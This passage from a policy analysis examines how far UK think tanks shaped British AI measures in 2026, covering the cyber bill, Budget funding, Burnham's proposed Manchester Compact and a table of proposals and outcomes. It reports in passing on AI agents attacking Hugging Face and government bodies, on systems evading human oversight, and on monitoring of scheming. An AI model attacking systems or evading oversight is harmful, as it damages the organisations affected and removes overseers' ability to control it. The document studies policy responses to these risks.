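The next session began in May 2026, and by October there was still no bill. Kanishka Narayan said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

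The first reason is a shortage that the government is spending money to end. The second is wrong as he put it. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that copies protected work without a licence risks being sued by the owners, but training itself is not banned, and a developer with licences for all its data can train any model it likes.

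Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee that international principles should come before a national law. He hopes to agree them at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The government has set no timetable for its bill, but if it waits for the summit, the bill will come at least three years and four months after Labour was elected on a promise to introduce it.

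The delay matters for CLTR because Tommy Shaffer Shane wrote his 34 emergency proposals with the AI bill in mind. Without that bill, any proposal that needs a law has to fit into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers hospitals, utilities and other essential services and their suppliers. A duty on an AI developer in California would therefore have to be imposed through its customers.

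### The measures of October 2026

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the measures Narayan announced on 12 October. The government had made the most progress on using frontier AI in its own cyber defences. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and ministers would now extend the pilots.

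The rest was at an earlier stage. Ministers would explore changes to the cyber bill to protect essential services from AI, including from systems that evade human oversight, and look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving autonomous agents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Narayan also promised support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

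Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the package contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. That was true at the time, but a week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation.

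Smith and Miller disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith argues that if an energy company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could then require tests and impose sanctions. Miller describes a much smaller power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith thinks the clause goes too far and Miller thinks the bill does not go far enough, so each has a reason to favour their own reading. Secondary legislation will probably settle how far the clause reaches.

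On the narrower reading, the government has adopted part of the first of CLTR's three proposed emergency powers, the one over information. The third is a power to restrict access to a model. In early September ministers were exploring a power to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Narayan did not include it in the measures he announced in October, and in the meantime the government had rejected Lord Clement-Jones's proposed kill switch.

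John Healey, the chancellor, put money behind some of this in the Budget of 28 October. Professional Security, a trade magazine, lists these sums:

- £120 million more for AISI, which is about two years of its present budget
- £140 million more for the Sovereign AI Unit, on top of the £500 million it started with
- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents
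- £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative
- £154 million for cyber defences

The biosecurity money is for work that combines CLTR's two main subjects, and it is about three times what the whole programme that *Future Proof* proposed in 2021 would have cost in a year. There is no sign that the Treasury had that programme in mind.

Healey also announced a Data Centre Covenant. According to Chapman's *UK Budget 2026* (2026), operators of strategically important data centres would get priority for grid connections if they created jobs, supported local communities and protected water supplies, and some could build their own power stations. In July 2025, TBI had wanted the grid operator to prioritise data centres, as had nearly everyone trying to build one.

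### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham put AI at the top of the G20's agenda because of AISI's letter of 30 November. AISI's directors warned that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber task an AI system could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

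10 Downing Street sets out the four guardrails Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, used for science and medicine and kept away from people who would misuse it.

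The agreement would be called the Manchester Compact. AISI was to publish proposed technical standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. At home, Burnham set up an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs, and promised to pass the cyber bill, which would make operators report serious attacks within 24 hours. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

The Compact would need American agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and America is a member. Donald Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported. Britain could get him to sign a text about keeping humans in control, since few leaders would argue against that, but it would be harder to get him to accept a duty on American companies to report incidents.

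### Proposals and outcomes

The table includes AISI and Clifford for comparison, though neither is a think tank. Proposals that ministers did not adopt have no grade because there is no link to assess.

| Proposal | Author and date | What government did | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit to back British AI companies | Clifford, January 2025 | Set up Sovereign AI and later added £140 million | Acknowledged |
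| A warning that AI could outpace human control | AISI, November 2026 | Burnham quoted it when he proposed the Manchester Compact | Acknowledged |
| AI throughout public services | TBI, 2024 | Adopted this aim in the Action Plan | Documented contact: TBI paid a member of the plan's team |
| Early work on a national data library | TBI, by May 2025 | Kyle asked officials to work with TBI | Documented contact |
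| Detecting and governing loss of control | CLTR, February 2026 | £40 million for the National Agentic Security Unit | Documented contact: AISI paid for CLTR's Observatory |
| A council of AI ministers | Policy Exchange, 2025 | AI Cabinet Committee | Documented contact: Narayan had endorsed the report |
| Power to get information from AI companies in a crisis | CLTR, September 2025 | Clause on incidents involving AI agents | Resemblance only |
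| Priority for data centres on the grid | TBI, July 2025 | Data Centre Covenant | Resemblance only |
| One body responsible for biological threats | CLTR, 2021 | National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which may be much narrower | Resemblance only |
| International regulation of frontier AI | Blair and Hague, 2023 | Manchester Compact, which would not create a regulator | Resemblance only |
| Power to restrict access to a model | CLTR, September 2025 | Explored in September 2026, absent from October's measures | Not adopted |
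| Possible licences for frontier developers | CLTR and CETaS, 2023 | Companies still decide what to release | Not adopted |
| Compulsory audits of high-risk AI | Powell and Jung, 2026 | Burnham wants independent checks, but has proposed no law | Not adopted |
| A ban on superintelligence | Browne, 2026 | Narayan claimed that one existed in effect | Not adopted |
| A legal kill switch | Clement-Jones, 2026 | Opposed the amendment | Rejected |
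| Winding down the Turing's AI work | Blair and Hague, 2023 | Kept funding the Turing, then pushed it towards defence | Not adopted |

Neither of the acknowledged proposals came from a think tank. Ministers had commissioned Clifford's plan, and AISI works for them, so they could credit both without seeming to take orders from outsiders. The Cabinet Office did not credit a think tank for any measure in its announcement of 12 October, nor did Downing Street in its announcement of 30 November. This is weak evidence that think tanks had no influence, because press releases rarely credit them.

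Some of the contacts in the table are also slight. Narayan endorsed the Policy Exchange report while a backbencher, and Burnham, who set up the committee, may never have read it. Prime ministers have also long used committees of senior ministers to take charge of a subject. AISI's funding for the Observatory shows that officials thought CLTR's monitoring worth funding, but not that they took the idea for a new unit from CLTR.

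### What else could explain these decisions?

The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which forced services offline in late November, explains part of what Burnham announced on the 30th. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and promised an amendment to the cyber bill committing ministers to review whether the bill should cover government services as well as private operators. The attack came too late to influence October's measures or the Budget.

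Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thought it had taken the attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The Financial Times said the issue had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July. Both judgements are a little unfair, since he created an AI Taskforce in his first week as prime minister. But that Taskforce was mostly about growth and public services, whereas by the end of November he was talking about AI's dangers.

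The summer's incidents explain the timing of the October measures better than CLTR's proposals do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and by early October there were reports of agents attacking government bodies in Australia, America and Canada. Miller writes that the Hugging Face attack is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the cyber bill. CLTR had published its proposals more than nine months before that attack, and ministers had brought forward none of the new powers in that time. They tabled a clause about three months after the attack.

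The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fully explain the pressure over the cyber bill. Howse (2026) reported that parliamentarians complained on 14 July of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. They already thought the gap mattered, and CLTR is a plausible influence, along with several campaign groups and the parliamentarians' own reading of the news.

Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI added to the pressure in September. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it at Prime Minister's Questions on the same day that two Anthropic researchers, one of whom was resigning, warned that AI could kill everyone. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the researchers by calling for an international treaty on superintelligence, nearly three months before Burnham proposed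 his Compact.

Company lobbying is harder to date because it is continuous. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, two days before he announced the guardrails, and asked both what governments should be doing. Amodei had just published principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, testing and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Two of Burnham's guardrails address similar measures. These conversations count as documented contact by the table's standard, and no think tank has equally direct evidence of its part in the guardrails.

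Companies may also have helped to keep the AI bill out of Parliament. Britain wants their data centres and early access to their models, and a minister who needs both will hesitate to regulate them. But the companies don't all want the same thing. Amodei set out what a law should contain in the same month that Burnham said a British one could wait. The wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington seems to explain the delay at least as well.

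The evidence of influence is strongest for AISI's advice, which Burnham quoted to MPs and had published. But AISI has ties to CLTR through Jade Leung and the Observatory, so an argument in an AISI letter to the prime minister could have started at CLTR, and he would have no way of knowing. The argument could equally have started with AISI's own tests, which CLTR can't run.

### Why a match doesn't prove influence

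TBI, the Social Market Foundation, the Centre for British Progress and a taskforce of technology companies all complained about the electricity grid before Healey offered data centres priority. If TBI had never published its paper, he would still have heard about the problem from the other three. A proposal influenced a decision only if the decision would have been different, or later, without it, and similar wording in the proposal and the policy can't establish that.

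Long lists of proposals also produce matches with government policy by chance. If each of Shaffer Shane's 34 proposals had an independent 10% chance of resembling something ministers would have done anyway, three or four would match on average, and the chance of at least one match would be about 97%. CLTR could honestly report this as a success without having changed what the government did.

Sometimes a think tank gets the idea for a proposal from the government. For example, a researcher on secondment might learn that officials are working on incident reporting, then return to the think tank and write a paper recommending it. If the minister announces the policy six months later, the paper may seem to have prompted it, even though officials had the idea first. This is a real possibility for CLTR and TBI, which have both had staff inside DSIT.

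A shared unusual detail would be more convincing than a broad similarity. If the National Agentic Security Unit adopted the Observatory's 0 to 9 scale for scoring evidence of scheming, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. A dated draft would be stronger evidence still, as would a message like Kyle's, which had TBI's work attached. Most of the links in the table have no such evidence.

The table can't show influence that stopped something from happening. If a think tank persuaded an official in September to drop the power to restrict access to AI models, the only public trace would be a clause missing from the bill. Company lobbyists also do much of their work this way, so counting adopted proposals probably understates what they achieve.
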